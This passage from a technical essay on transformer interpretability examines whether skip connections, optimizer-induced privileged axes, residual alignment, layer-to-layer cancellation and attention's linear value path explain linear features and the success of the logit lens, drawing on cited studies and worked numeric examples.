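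Features seem to skip a block because the block's weights are small, so it adds little. How blocks overwrite features is less clear. Longon tested whether blocks cancel an old feature by writing negative values when it is present. Overwriting channels showed the expected negative correlation in only one of the three blocks tested.

A feature can remain even when the ratio is low. In the last block, nearly all channels still responded somewhat to the input's preferred image, and Longon suspects that the block's own features often resemble the old ones and make them redundant. Some mixed channels also kept a related meaning, with the input responding to a small version of a pattern, such as black dots, and the block adding a response to a larger version. Longon warns that the criteria for finding such channels probably let in some false positives. Still, channels with the same kind of skip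 connection can differ in whether they keep their meaning after a block.

### What an MLP can do without its skip connection

One neuron is enough to move one concept, but changing all the coordinates between two layers is harder. If the stream enters a layer as $Qx$ and should leave in the coordinates given by $Q'$, the layer has to write its usual output in the new coordinates plus the extra term $(Q'-Q)x$, because the skip connection still carries $Qx$. A GPT-2 with a rotation at every layer, as nostalgebraist imagined it, would have to write such a term at every layer.

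Whether an MLP can produce such a linear term exactly depends on its nonlinear function. Mijoski and Karbevski's main theorem answers a closely related question, which is whether a plain MLP can compute the same function as an MLP of equal width together with its skip connection:

$$x + \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{MLP}'(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Width here means the number of neurons. The MLPs have no biases before the nonlinear function, as is common in modern transformers, and the theorem leaves out normalization.

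The answer is never for the functions that Mijoski and Karbevski list as current in frontier language models (ReLU², ReGLU, SwiGLU and GeGLU). ReLU² squares the output of ReLU. The other three are gated, which means each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other.

The proof uses inputs close to zero. If the input shrinks tenfold, the output of either MLP shrinks about a hundredfold, but the copied $x$ shrinks only tenfold. The two sides therefore cannot be equal for all inputs. The same reasoning applies to stacks of such layers of any depth, however many neurons the plain MLP has.

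An MLP of this kind, without normalization, cannot exactly copy $x$ or compute any other nonzero linear map of $x$. Changing the stream's coordinates would require it to compute one such map, $(Q'-Q)x$, so it cannot change them exactly.

ReLU and GELU, a smooth variant of it, allow rare exceptions. For both functions,

$$\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$$

so reversing the sign of a neuron's input weights changes its output by a linear term. A plain MLP can use such reversals to supply the missing $x$, but only if there is a set $S$ of neurons whose input and output weights satisfy

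$$W_{out}^{S}\,W_{in}^{S} = -I$$

This amounts to $d^2$ exact equations, which randomly drawn weights satisfy with probability zero. Adding $d$ neurons, a quarter more in an MLP of typical width, nearly always removes the obstacle. The question remains open for stacks of ReLU or GELU layers.

However, two unequal functions can differ by too little to matter. Mijoski and Karbevski note that two distinct blocks can approximate each other to any tolerance. For the functions with no exceptions, the proof shows a mismatch near zero but sets no minimum for the difference elsewhere.

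Karbevski and Mijoski tested how closely an MLP with a skip connection can imitate a change of coordinates. Their targets were GELU MLPs with random weights, plus a random linear map. They trained an MLP of the same size, with a skip connection, to match these targets. With 256, 512 and 768 dimensions, the trained MLP came within 4–6% of the target, while the best purely linear map was off by 11–14%. This suggests that a skip connection does little to prevent an approximate change of coordinates. It does not show that trained transformers change coordinates in this way, because the targets were artificial and errors of this size could build up over many layers.

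Mijoski and Karbevski's theorem gives premise 2 little support, because it shows only that skip connections change which functions a network of a given size can compute exactly, and trained layers only need to change coordinates approximately.

### Preferred axes in the stream

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every model examined so far, a handful of the stream's coordinates hold values hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. If any rotation of the stream gave an equally good transformer, we would expect no single coordinate to be special.

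Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated where such axes come from. Their main measure was kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. The version called excess kurtosis is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(v-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. It is zero for a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. If concepts lay along random directions, each would spread over many coordinates, and the coordinates of a typical vector would look Gaussian. In a model with 200 million parameters, the excess kurtosis was far above zero. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the same vectors, it fell to almost exactly zero.

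LayerNorm doesn't seem to cause the extreme values, although it treats coordinates individually. A model that instead used a version of RMSNorm with no preferred axes had, if anything, more extreme values. Rounding errors don't seem to explain them either, since rotating a finished model's weights barely changed its performance. Transformers evidently don't need preferred axes. The researchers trained a model with a different fixed rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and it performed as well as the original, with excess kurtosis in its stream close to zero.

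That left the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The usual choice, Adam, scales each weight's update by that weight's own history of gradients, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such dependence. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimizer. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

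Other work also links the extreme values to the optimizer. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a variant of Adam that keeps its gradient statistics in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminates these values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer. That model also lacks the usual extreme values.

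*S2D* (2026) concludes from such evidence that the extreme magnitudes are preventable artifacts of training. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes that in a model that already has them, they influence attention, and removing them can make the model worse.

Skip connections contribute by keeping large values in place once they exist. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, compare two ways of computing a layer's output from an input with excess kurtosis $\gamma_x$:

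$$y_j = \sum_i W_{ij}\,\phi(x_i) \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma_y = O\!\left(\frac{\gamma_x}{d}\right), \qquad y_j = x_j + \sum_i W_{ij}\,\phi(x_i) \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma_y = O\!\left(\gamma_x + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and $O$ gives an upper bound up to a constant factor. Without the skip connection, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all $d$ old ones, and sums of many independent numbers tend towards a Gaussian distribution. The skip connection adds the old value of coordinate $j$ to the new one, so an extreme value stays in the same coordinate.

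Kurtosis can still fall under the formula for the residual case. If a layer's write is Gaussian and independent of the stream, with a tenth of the stream's variance, one addition leaves $1/1.1^2$, or 83%, of the excess kurtosis. But dense mixing in a stream of 1,280 dimensions would leave only on the order of a thousandth.

Ji and colleagues assume that the coordinates are independent, which is not true of a trained network, and they present the analysis as an idealization. Their experimental results are consistent with it. In a residual transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, excess kurtosis grew throughout training. With an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole, it grew less but remained high. In a transformer without skip connections, trained with the same matrix-based optimizer, excess kurtosis stayed near zero (0.26 at layer 16).

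According to the analysis, though, removing skip connections is not enough unless the weight matrices also start out orthogonal and the optimizer keeps them close to orthogonal.

Skip connections alone don't seem to cause the extreme values, because Caples and Neuhaus's SGD model also had skip connections and its excess kurtosis was near zero. More plausibly, Adam creates the large coordinates and the skip connections carry them from layer to layer. If so, skip connections help at least these directions persist through the network.

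This evidence has little bearing on whether concepts are linear features. Kurtosis measures whether activity lines up with the coordinate axes, and a concept can have a direction that lies along none of them. By Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's reasoning, coordinates should be near-Gaussian if each concept has its own direction spread over many coordinates, so the near-Gaussian activations of transformers without skip connections are compatible with linear features.

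## Whether layers write in the directions the output reads

Layers can share coordinates and still write along directions that the output matrix ignores, in which case the logit lens returns nonsense. Premise 3 therefore needs an explanation of why the middle layers would move the vector towards the answer. One candidate is that training favours layers that each improve the current guess a little. Image classifiers with skip connections largely fit this description, but language models fit it less well because many of their layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote.

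### Small steps downhill

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss. For a language model, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Applying the output matrix to a middle vector $h$ also gives a prediction, which has its own loss, $\mathcal{L}(h)$. The gradient of this loss at $h$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a layer adds a small vector $f(h)$, then

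$$\mathcal{L}(h + f(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + f(h)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h)}{\partial h}$$

So a small write lowers the loss if its dot product with the gradient is negative, which means that it points at least partly downhill. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, applied this approximation at every block from $i$ to the last:

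$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training lowers the left side, which it can do by making every term in the sum negative. The researchers conclude that skip connections encourage each block to move the current guess in a direction that lowers the loss.

The earlier two-layer network illustrates one such step. After layer 1, its vector is (1, 2), and the two coordinates are the logits of tokens A and B. Softmax gives A a probability of 27%, so if A is the correct token, the loss is 1.31. The gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, or (0.27 − 1, 0.73 − 0) = (−0.73, 0.73).

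| Layer 2 writes | Change in loss by the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | −0.146 | −0.142 |
| (1, −1) | −1.46 | −1.00 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |

The formula is accurate for the small step. For layer 2's actual write, (1, −1), it predicts a negative loss, which is impossible. The last write raises both logits equally, so it leaves the prediction unchanged. The argument gives no reason why a layer would not write along such a direction, and in a stream with thousands of dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

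The argument has two gaps. Training lowers only the total across layers, so one layer can raise the loss if later layers lower it by more. The formula also doesn't require a skip connection, because any layer that turns $h$ into $g(h)$ can be described as adding $g(h) - h$. In a network without skip connections, however, nothing keeps that difference small, and the loss at a middle layer is arbitrary because each layer can have its own coordinates. Skip connections make that loss well defined and small steps easy.

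The direct path, which plain networks lack, also carries an exact copy of the gradient at the final vector back to every layer. This pushes even early layers to write along the directions that the output matrix reads. The gradient that passes back through the later layers can outweigh or cancel this push, so experiments are needed to tell whether layers do move the vector in a direction that lowers the loss.

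### From deleted layers to iterative estimation

The idea of gradual refinement came from a puzzling result about ResNets. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from trained image classifiers without retraining them. Deleting any layer from a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 blocks, deleting one block usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one that reduces the image's resolution had a modest effect. With 10 blocks deleted, the error was only around 20%. The error also rose smoothly as more blocks were swapped.

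Veit and colleagues explained this by counting paths. Deleting one block leaves half of the ResNet's $2^{54}$ paths intact, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network breaks its only path. They compared the ResNet to an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are averaged.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that this leaves open how a layer can still work when its input has changed. They proposed that all the blocks between two changes of resolution, which they call a stage, estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others improve it, so the network can lose one of them. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value it is converging to, then the average error over all images should be zero:

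$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_i^k - A_i\big] = 0$$

They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. But the test is easy to pass because the equation compares only averages. A block that replaced a feature with an unrelated one that had the same average would satisfy it. The shrinking spread is also weak evidence if the target is the stage's own final output, because even a sum of unrelated steps gets closer to its total as fewer steps remain.

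The images that activate individual channels give more specific evidence. In a student project, *Visualizing Residual Networks*, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) found the nine images that most strongly activated each channel of a 50-layer ResNet. For one channel in the last stage, the number of these images showing a tandem bicycle rose from one after the first block to six after the second and nine after the third. They selected this example for its clarity. Among channels they chose at random, some became more selective in this way, one barely changed, and one responded to nothing recognizable until the second block. In AlexNet, which has no residual connections, they found few matching pairs of channels in neighbouring layers.

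Researchers later repeated the deletion test on transformers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers, only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other made the predictions almost imperceptibly worse. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in language models. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on the top next token.

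We would expect this robustness if layers make small improvements to a shared guess, but a layer that wrote a small vector along a direction that nothing later in the network reads could be deleted with just as little effect. The plain network may collapse only because deleting a layer gives the next layer a vector in different coordinates from those it was trained on.

### Measuring the direction of each step

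Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the quantity in their formula directly. They trained four kinds of ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and computed the cosine similarity between each block's write and the gradient of the loss. The similarity was negative for every block and more negative for later blocks.

The early blocks fit the argument less well. In two of the four networks, the first block's write was up to twice as long as the vector it was added to, so the small-step approximation fails there. Deleting that block ruined the network's performance. The researchers concluded that early blocks learn new representations and later ones refine them. When they applied the final classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose very gradually. Much of the improvement came from borderline images, which needed less than a 10% change in probability to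 switch between right and wrong. The last block lowered the loss on training images but raised it on test images.

The tuned lens paper repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine similarity was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but this is far more than chance, since only 5% of random pairs of vectors with the same number of dimensions had a similarity below −0.0006.

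A cosine of −0.05 means that only 0.25% of the write's squared length lies along the gradient. The cosine is small partly because the gradient depends on which token actually comes next, which no layer can predict with certainty. It is also consistent with layers writing a lot of information that other layers or token positions need but the output matrix never reads. Language models thus take steps in the right direction on average, but most of what their layers write lies in other directions.

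The layers' steps are at least small enough for the argument to apply. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in the OPT models, the residual stream vector is much longer than what each layer adds to it, except in the first layer. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) reports that nearly all layers of GPT-2 lower the loss on average, on prompts made from idioms. But progress need not be steady. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes a dip towards wrong answers in the middle layers of language models before later layers recover.

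### Residual Alignment

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, found a much stricter pattern in image classifiers. For each block of a trained ResNet, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the block's write responds to a small change in its input. They then split each Jacobian into singular vectors and singular values. The top right singular vector is the input direction to which the block responds most strongly, the top left singular vector is the direction of that response, and the top singular value is its strength. Trained networks had four properties:

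1. For a given image, the vectors after successive blocks lie on a straight line, at equal distances.
2. The top left and right singular vectors match each other, and they also match from block to block.
3. In fully connected ResNets, the rank of each Jacobian is at most the number of classes, so a block responds along no more directions than there are classes.
4. The top singular value is inversely proportional to depth, so it is about $1/i$ at block $i$.

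For two classes, the first property follows from the other three. Suppose every block responds only along the same direction $u$, and block $i$ does so with strength $1/i$. The first block then multiplies the vector's component along $u$ by 2, the second by 3/2, and the third by 4/3. A component of 1 becomes 2, then 3, then 4, while the rest of the vector stays the same. If the classifier is linear, its scores also change in equal steps. The middle layers are then highly readable, because a reading taken halfway through the network lies halfway between the first and the last.

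The main networks had 16 residual blocks, either fully connected with 512 units per layer or convolutional. Li and Papyan trained them on five image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. The alignment was absent before training and appeared in all settings. It covered more directions when there were more classes and became stronger when training skipped blocks at random. But in one network trained on CIFAR-10, the $1/i$ pattern held only in roughly the last ten blocks.

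To test the role of skip connections, the researchers trained 8-block networks with and without them. Without skip connections, the top singular vectors of different blocks no longer matched. The comparison covers only half the depth of the main experiments because the 16-block network failed to converge without skip connections.

Li and Papyan conclude that skip connections cause the alignment. The control supports this for singular vectors, but it doesn't show that the plain network had stopped refining its prediction. A plain network's units can be reordered at each layer without changing its output, but the reordering scrambles the singular vectors. Two layers could therefore do equivalent work and still appear unaligned.

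Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, also affects the alignment. The researchers set it to 0.1 for convolutional networks and to 0.01 or 0.05 for fully connected ones. They say that a large penalty strengthens the alignment without harming accuracy. Not all the networks that showed the alignment were accurate; the fully connected ones reached 58% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on CIFAR-100.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why the penalty has this effect. It considers a simplified problem with two classes and one input, in which training can choose each block's Jacobian $J_i$ freely but pays for its size:

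$$\min_{w,\,J_1,\dots,J_L}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(w^\top \prod_{i=1}^{L}(I + J_i)\,\Delta_x,\; y\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert J_i\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta_x$ is the input, $y$ its label, $w$ the direction the classifier reads, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each path through the network. For matrices of a given size, each term is largest when all the blocks respond along $w$. Alignment therefore achieves a large score with the smallest penalty, and Li and Papyan prove that one of the best solutions has this form.

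This is the most direct theoretical support for the idea that layers write in the directions the output reads. It also gives some support to nostalgebraist's suggestion that weight decay helps the logit lens work. But the Jacobians of real blocks can't be set freely for each input, and the theorem shows only that an aligned solution exists, not that training finds it.

The experiments in *Residual Alignment* cover only image classification, where the network picks one of at most 100 classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and it also uses its vector at one position to compute the vectors at later positions.

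In a follow-up from the same group, *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) looked for the pattern in more than 30 language models. The top singular vectors of different layers partly matched. The match emerged during training, was strongest between neighbouring layers, and was closer in models with better benchmark scores. The study did not include models without skip connections as a control.

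In language models, a token's vector mostly does not follow a straight line through the layers. Aubry and colleagues measured straightness with a score that is 1 when the vector moves along a line. The score averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. A 32-layer model whose steps were all at right angles would score $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. Training therefore straightens the path, but the path is still closer to a series of right-angle turns than to a line.

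### Traces in the weights

A better-matched comparison of networks with and without skip connections comes from work on a different problem. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, wanted to tell from the weights alone whether one language model descends from another. They multiplied each block's output matrix by its input matrix, ignoring the nonlinear function in between, and computed

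$$M = W_{out}W_{in}, \qquad s(M) = \frac{|\mathrm{tr}(M)|}{\lVert M\rVert_F}$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(M)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score $s$ is high if the block tends to write a multiple of its own input. One can test how distinctive this is by shuffling the input and output matrices of all the blocks and trying to match them again by choosing the highest-scoring pairs.

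This method matched every pair correctly in ResNet-24, a 24-block residual network trained on CIFAR-10. It matched 3%, which is chance, in PlainNet-24, the same network without skip connections. Both networks reached a similar loss, so poor training probably doesn't explain the difference. They were also three times as deep as the networks in Li and Papyan's control. The method also matched every pair of MLP matrices in models from six language model families, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

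Thakur and Khoury suggest that the pattern arises because the skip connection leaves each block only a correction to learn, and because the updates to the block's two matrices depend on each other. They call this "a plausible mechanism, not a proven cause". In one test, they swapped the output matrices' gradients between blocks during training, which lowered the final score by 68%. This supports the claim that the two matrices learn together, but it doesn't explain why their product should line up with the block's input in particular.

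The coordinate problem applies here too. In a plain network, a layer's output coordinates can change while its input coordinates stay the same, which turns $M$ into $QM$ and can give it almost any trace. With skip connections, both must change together, so $M$ becomes $QMQ^{-1}$, which has the same trace. PlainNet-24's low score may therefore mean only that nothing ties each layer's input coordinates to its output coordinates.

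The result is also not evidence that blocks write towards the answer, since the score involves neither the output matrix nor the loss. In the GPT-2 models, 86% of the traces were negative, which suggests that a typical block instead subtracts a little of what it reads. For example, if $M$ were −0.2 times the identity matrix, the block would shrink its input by a fifth, which would weaken the vector's current prediction without changing the top token.

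### Layers that cancel each other

Comparing the layers' writes directly also shows subtraction. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) computed the cosine similarity between what each pair of layers added to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of text. They counted an attention layer and the MLP after it as one layer. If layers only built on each other's work, the similarities should be zero or positive. This mostly held for layers further apart, but adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4.

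The effect appeared in five of the seven open model families tested: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. It was absent from GPT-2 and Phi, possibly because of how those models use dropout, which switches off random units during training. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learns it, and addition alone does not produce it.

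If two writes have the same length and a similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. This is much more than chance would produce, since even a similarity of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero for random vectors with 4,096 dimensions.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer opposes the previous layer's write in response to it, or whether both layers are responding to the same earlier signal. They scaled the first layer's write up or down before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the write. When they removed the write, the next layer often wrote in the same direction instead, as if replacing it. This shows that the second layer responds to the first, although such large changes put the model in states that never occur in normal use.

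They also examined which parts of a write the next layer cancels. They used the next layer's symmetrized Jacobian to measure how strongly that layer responds along each of the fifty directions in which the previous write was largest. A response of −1 cancels the input along a direction, and a response of 0.5 increases it by half. The responses clustered around these two values where adjacent layers opposed each other, and around 0 where they did not. The next layer seems to remove some directions and strengthen others instead of shrinking the whole write. However, these fifty directions account for little more than 15% of the write's variance, so the pattern may not hold for the rest.

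This selectivity distinguishes the finding from the negative traces in *Training Leaves Traces*. A block that subtracted a fixed fraction of the whole stream would cancel part of every earlier layer's output, not just the previous layer's. GPT-2 also has mostly negative traces but no correction between adjacent layers.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", a layer might mark the last group of digits as belonging to a hundred, a thousand and a million, and the next layer would keep only "million". Corrections were more frequent for numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, and later in long texts. The researchers did not test the proposal itself.

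Layers can refine a prediction gradually even when one cancels part of what another wrote. The argument from the loss requires only that each write point in a direction that lowers the loss, and two such writes can partly oppose each other. Suppose the vector starts at (0, 0), its coordinates are the logits of tokens A and B, and A is correct. One layer writes (2, 1), which favours A but also raises B. The next writes (0, −1), which removes the part that raised B. The cosine similarity between the two writes is −0.45, but the loss falls at both steps, from 0.69 to 0.31 and then to 0.13.

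Cancellation can therefore be a form of refinement. In these models, that depends on whether the cancelled part pointed in a direction that raises the loss, which none of these experiments measured. The gradient measurements come from Pythia, which was not among the seven families that Patrawala and colleagues tested. GPT-2, where nearly every layer lowers the loss, is one of the two families without the effect.

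Unlike the blocks in Li and Papyan's image classifiers, the layers in the five families that show this finding do not move the vector along a straight line towards the answer, since successive steps along a line would have a similarity of 1. A vector from the middle of one of these models also contains material that the next layer will remove, so the output matrix can read a direction in the stream that is not part of the answer the model is computing.

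## Attention as a linear map of its values

Skip connections carry a vector forward at one token position, while attention moves information between positions. The path through attention's value vectors is linear, so a concept stored as a direction at one token can arrive at another token as a direction too. This property does not depend on skip connections, so it might explain linear features even if adding layer outputs does not.

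### How a head moves a direction

An attention head multiplies the normalized vector $x_j$ at each position by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a shorter value vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. It averages the value vectors according to its attention weights, then multiplies the average by $W_O$ to bring it back to the size of the stream. Elhage and colleagues combine these steps into one formula for the head's output at position $i$:

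$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$, called the attention pattern, are positive and add up to 1. The matrix $W_O W_V$ is the same for every token and every input.

If the attention pattern and the normalization stay fixed, adding $\alpha u$ to $x_j$ changes the output at position $i$ by $\alpha A_{ij} W_O W_V u$, whatever else $x_j$ and the other tokens contain.

For example, take a stream with two dimensions and a head that reads the first coordinate and writes twice its value to the second, so that $W_O W_V$ turns $(a, b)$ into $(0, 2a)$. Token 1 has the vector (1, 3), token 2 has (3, 1), and their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The output is

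$$0.7\,(0, 2) + 0.3\,(0, 6) = (0, 3.2)$$

If we add $u$ = (1, 0), which might mark plural nouns, to token 1, the output becomes (0, 4.6). The change, (0, 1.4), is 0.7 times $W_O W_V u$. Adding $2u$ would change the output by (0, 2.8), and adding $u$ to token 2 instead would change it by (0, 0.6).

The head maps "plural" from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the feature is still a direction, but a different one. The head also discards the second coordinate of its input. With 64-dimensional values, a head can carry at most 64 independent directions.

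Some attention heads preserve the information they move. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices along the path from input token to logits for each of the 12 heads in a one-layer model. Ten of the heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised the logit of that token or of similar ones. In slightly larger models, some heads seemed to copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. The researchers caution that their measure of copying is imperfect.

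The matrices of two successive heads multiply into one, as with virtual weights. In a transformer with only attention layers and no normalization, the logits are therefore a linear function of the input tokens once every attention pattern is fixed. To fix the patterns, researchers run the model once to record them, then run it again using the recorded patterns.

### What freezing the pattern leaves out

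In an ordinary run, the model computes the pattern from the same vectors that it moves. Apart from a constant scale,

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are two more of the head's input matrices. If adding $u$ to token 1 also raises that token's score by 1, the weights move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.86 and 0.14. The output's second coordinate then rises by 1.07 instead of 1.4, because token 2, which had more to contribute, loses weight. A change to the receiving token's vector, $x_i$, can shift all the weights at once.

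An earlier head can therefore influence a later head by changing the information the later head moves or the tokens it attends to, and only the first effect is linear. In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, combining heads through their values alone contributed little, while second-layer attention patterns that depended on the first layer's output contributed much more.

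Normalization interferes with linearity here much as it does before the output matrix. After RMSNorm, adding (1, 0) to (1, 3) raises the first coordinate by 0.34 rather than the 0.45 that a fixed scale would give. The MLP layers then apply nonlinear functions to the head's output, so freezing the attention patterns does not make the whole model linear.

### Linear on one input

One can freeze these other steps too. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, treats each nonlinear step as a product of two factors and holds one of them at its value in the actual run. For RMSNorm this is the scale, and for attention it is the pattern. For a gated MLP, it is the factor that has passed through the nonlinear function. In models without bias terms, the final vector $y^*$ for an input sequence $x^*$ then becomes

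$$y^* = \sum_j J_j(x^*)\,x_j^*$$

with one matrix $J_j$ per token. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, this reproduced the output to about one part in a million at 32-bit precision. The matrices' strongest directions often corresponded to sensible words. For a prompt about the bridge out of Marin, which Llama 3.1 8B continued with "Golden", they included "bridge" and "highway".

However, the matrices differ for every sequence, and Golden notes that they change drastically even a short distance away. An exact match at a single input is also easy to get. For any function $f$ and any nonzero vector $x^*$, the matrix

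$$\frac{f(x^*)\,x^{*\top}}{\lVert x^*\rVert^2}$$

turns $x^*$ into $f(x^*)$. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because they come from the model's weights, but the exact match doesn't show how the model stores concepts.

A small gated unit shows the difference. Its input has two coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and it outputs their product, which is 1 when they match. We then hold the first coordinate fixed.

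| Input | Output | Frozen map | Direction it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 × second coordinate | (0, 1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 × second coordinate | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 × second coordinate | (0, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 × second coordinate | (0, −1) |

Every frozen map is exact, but the direction for "match" reverses between inputs, and no single direction separates the matching inputs from the others. To show that a concept has one direction, researchers have to find the direction on some inputs and test it on different ones.

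Golden also tested a frozen map on new prompts. With a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate", Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about Arizona by mentioning a Golden Gate Bridge trail in the Grand Canyon. But the paper gives only a few such examples, and in them Golden applies a whole matrix rather than adding one concept's direction.

### Separating attention from the skip connection

The formula for a head's output does not include the skip connection, which adds $x_i$ separately. When the attention pattern is fixed, a head's output is therefore linear in its values even in a transformer without skip connections.

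With skip connections, $u$ stays at its own token while attention adds $W_O W_V u$ to another. In an attention-only transformer without residual connections, only the heads carry $u$ forward, and each layer multiplies it by another $W_O W_V$. The result is still a direction, but it changes at each layer and need not be related to the rows of $W_U$. Attention's linearity in its values could therefore support linear features in such a network without making the logit lens work.

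Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV offer the opposite case, since they have skip connections but no softmax attention. They process text one token at a time and carry information forward in a state of fixed size. Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe its layers schematically, with $G_t$ here standing for the matrix that carries the old state forward:

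$$s_t = G_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $x_t$ the input to the recurrence and $y_t$ its output. In Mamba, the matrices that control the update depend on the text. If we hold them fixed, an earlier input $x_j$ contributes $C_t G_t \cdots G_{j+1} B_j x_j$ to the output at token $t$, which is linear in $x_j$.

These models therefore still transport information linearly, but they use other input-dependent factors in place of the attention pattern. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta et al., 2026) uses such a rewriting to compute attention-like weights for Mamba. But Mamba applies a nonlinear function before the recurrence, so the transport is linear in the recurrence's input, not in the stream vector.

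Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tested how well linear transport predicts effects in a trained model. The experiments used Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models whose state is a matrix. If one adds a small matrix $v w^\top$ to the state at one token, the logit of a word at a later token $t$ should change in proportion to

$$G\,(w\cdot q_t)\,(v\cdot u_{\mathrm{word}})$$

where $G$ is now the fraction of the state that the layer's forget gates have kept since then, $q_t$ the vector with which the layer reads the state, and $u_{\mathrm{word}}$ the word's row of the unembedding matrix. Without any fitted parameters, the formula reached a median $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction. This covers only eight learned writes at one head. The formula failed on Mamba-2, so linear transport can be an accurate description in one recurrent design and not in another.

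### Lenses and steering in Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether the usual interpretability methods for transformers work on RNNs. They argue that the tuned lens, which corrects the logit lens with a learned map for each layer, depends on only one architectural feature, skip connections around layers that normalize their input. They leave open whether the tuned lens works on the original transformer, which normalized after each addition.

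In Mamba, RWKV-v4 and Pythia transformers, all trained on the same text, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The logit lens worked about equally well in the later layers of Mamba and RWKV-v4.

The logit lens did much worse in Mamba's early layers because Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens returns the input token. The output matrix can decode these vectors, but they do not yet contain a prediction. This supports treating premise 3 as a claim about what layers write as well as whether they share coordinates.

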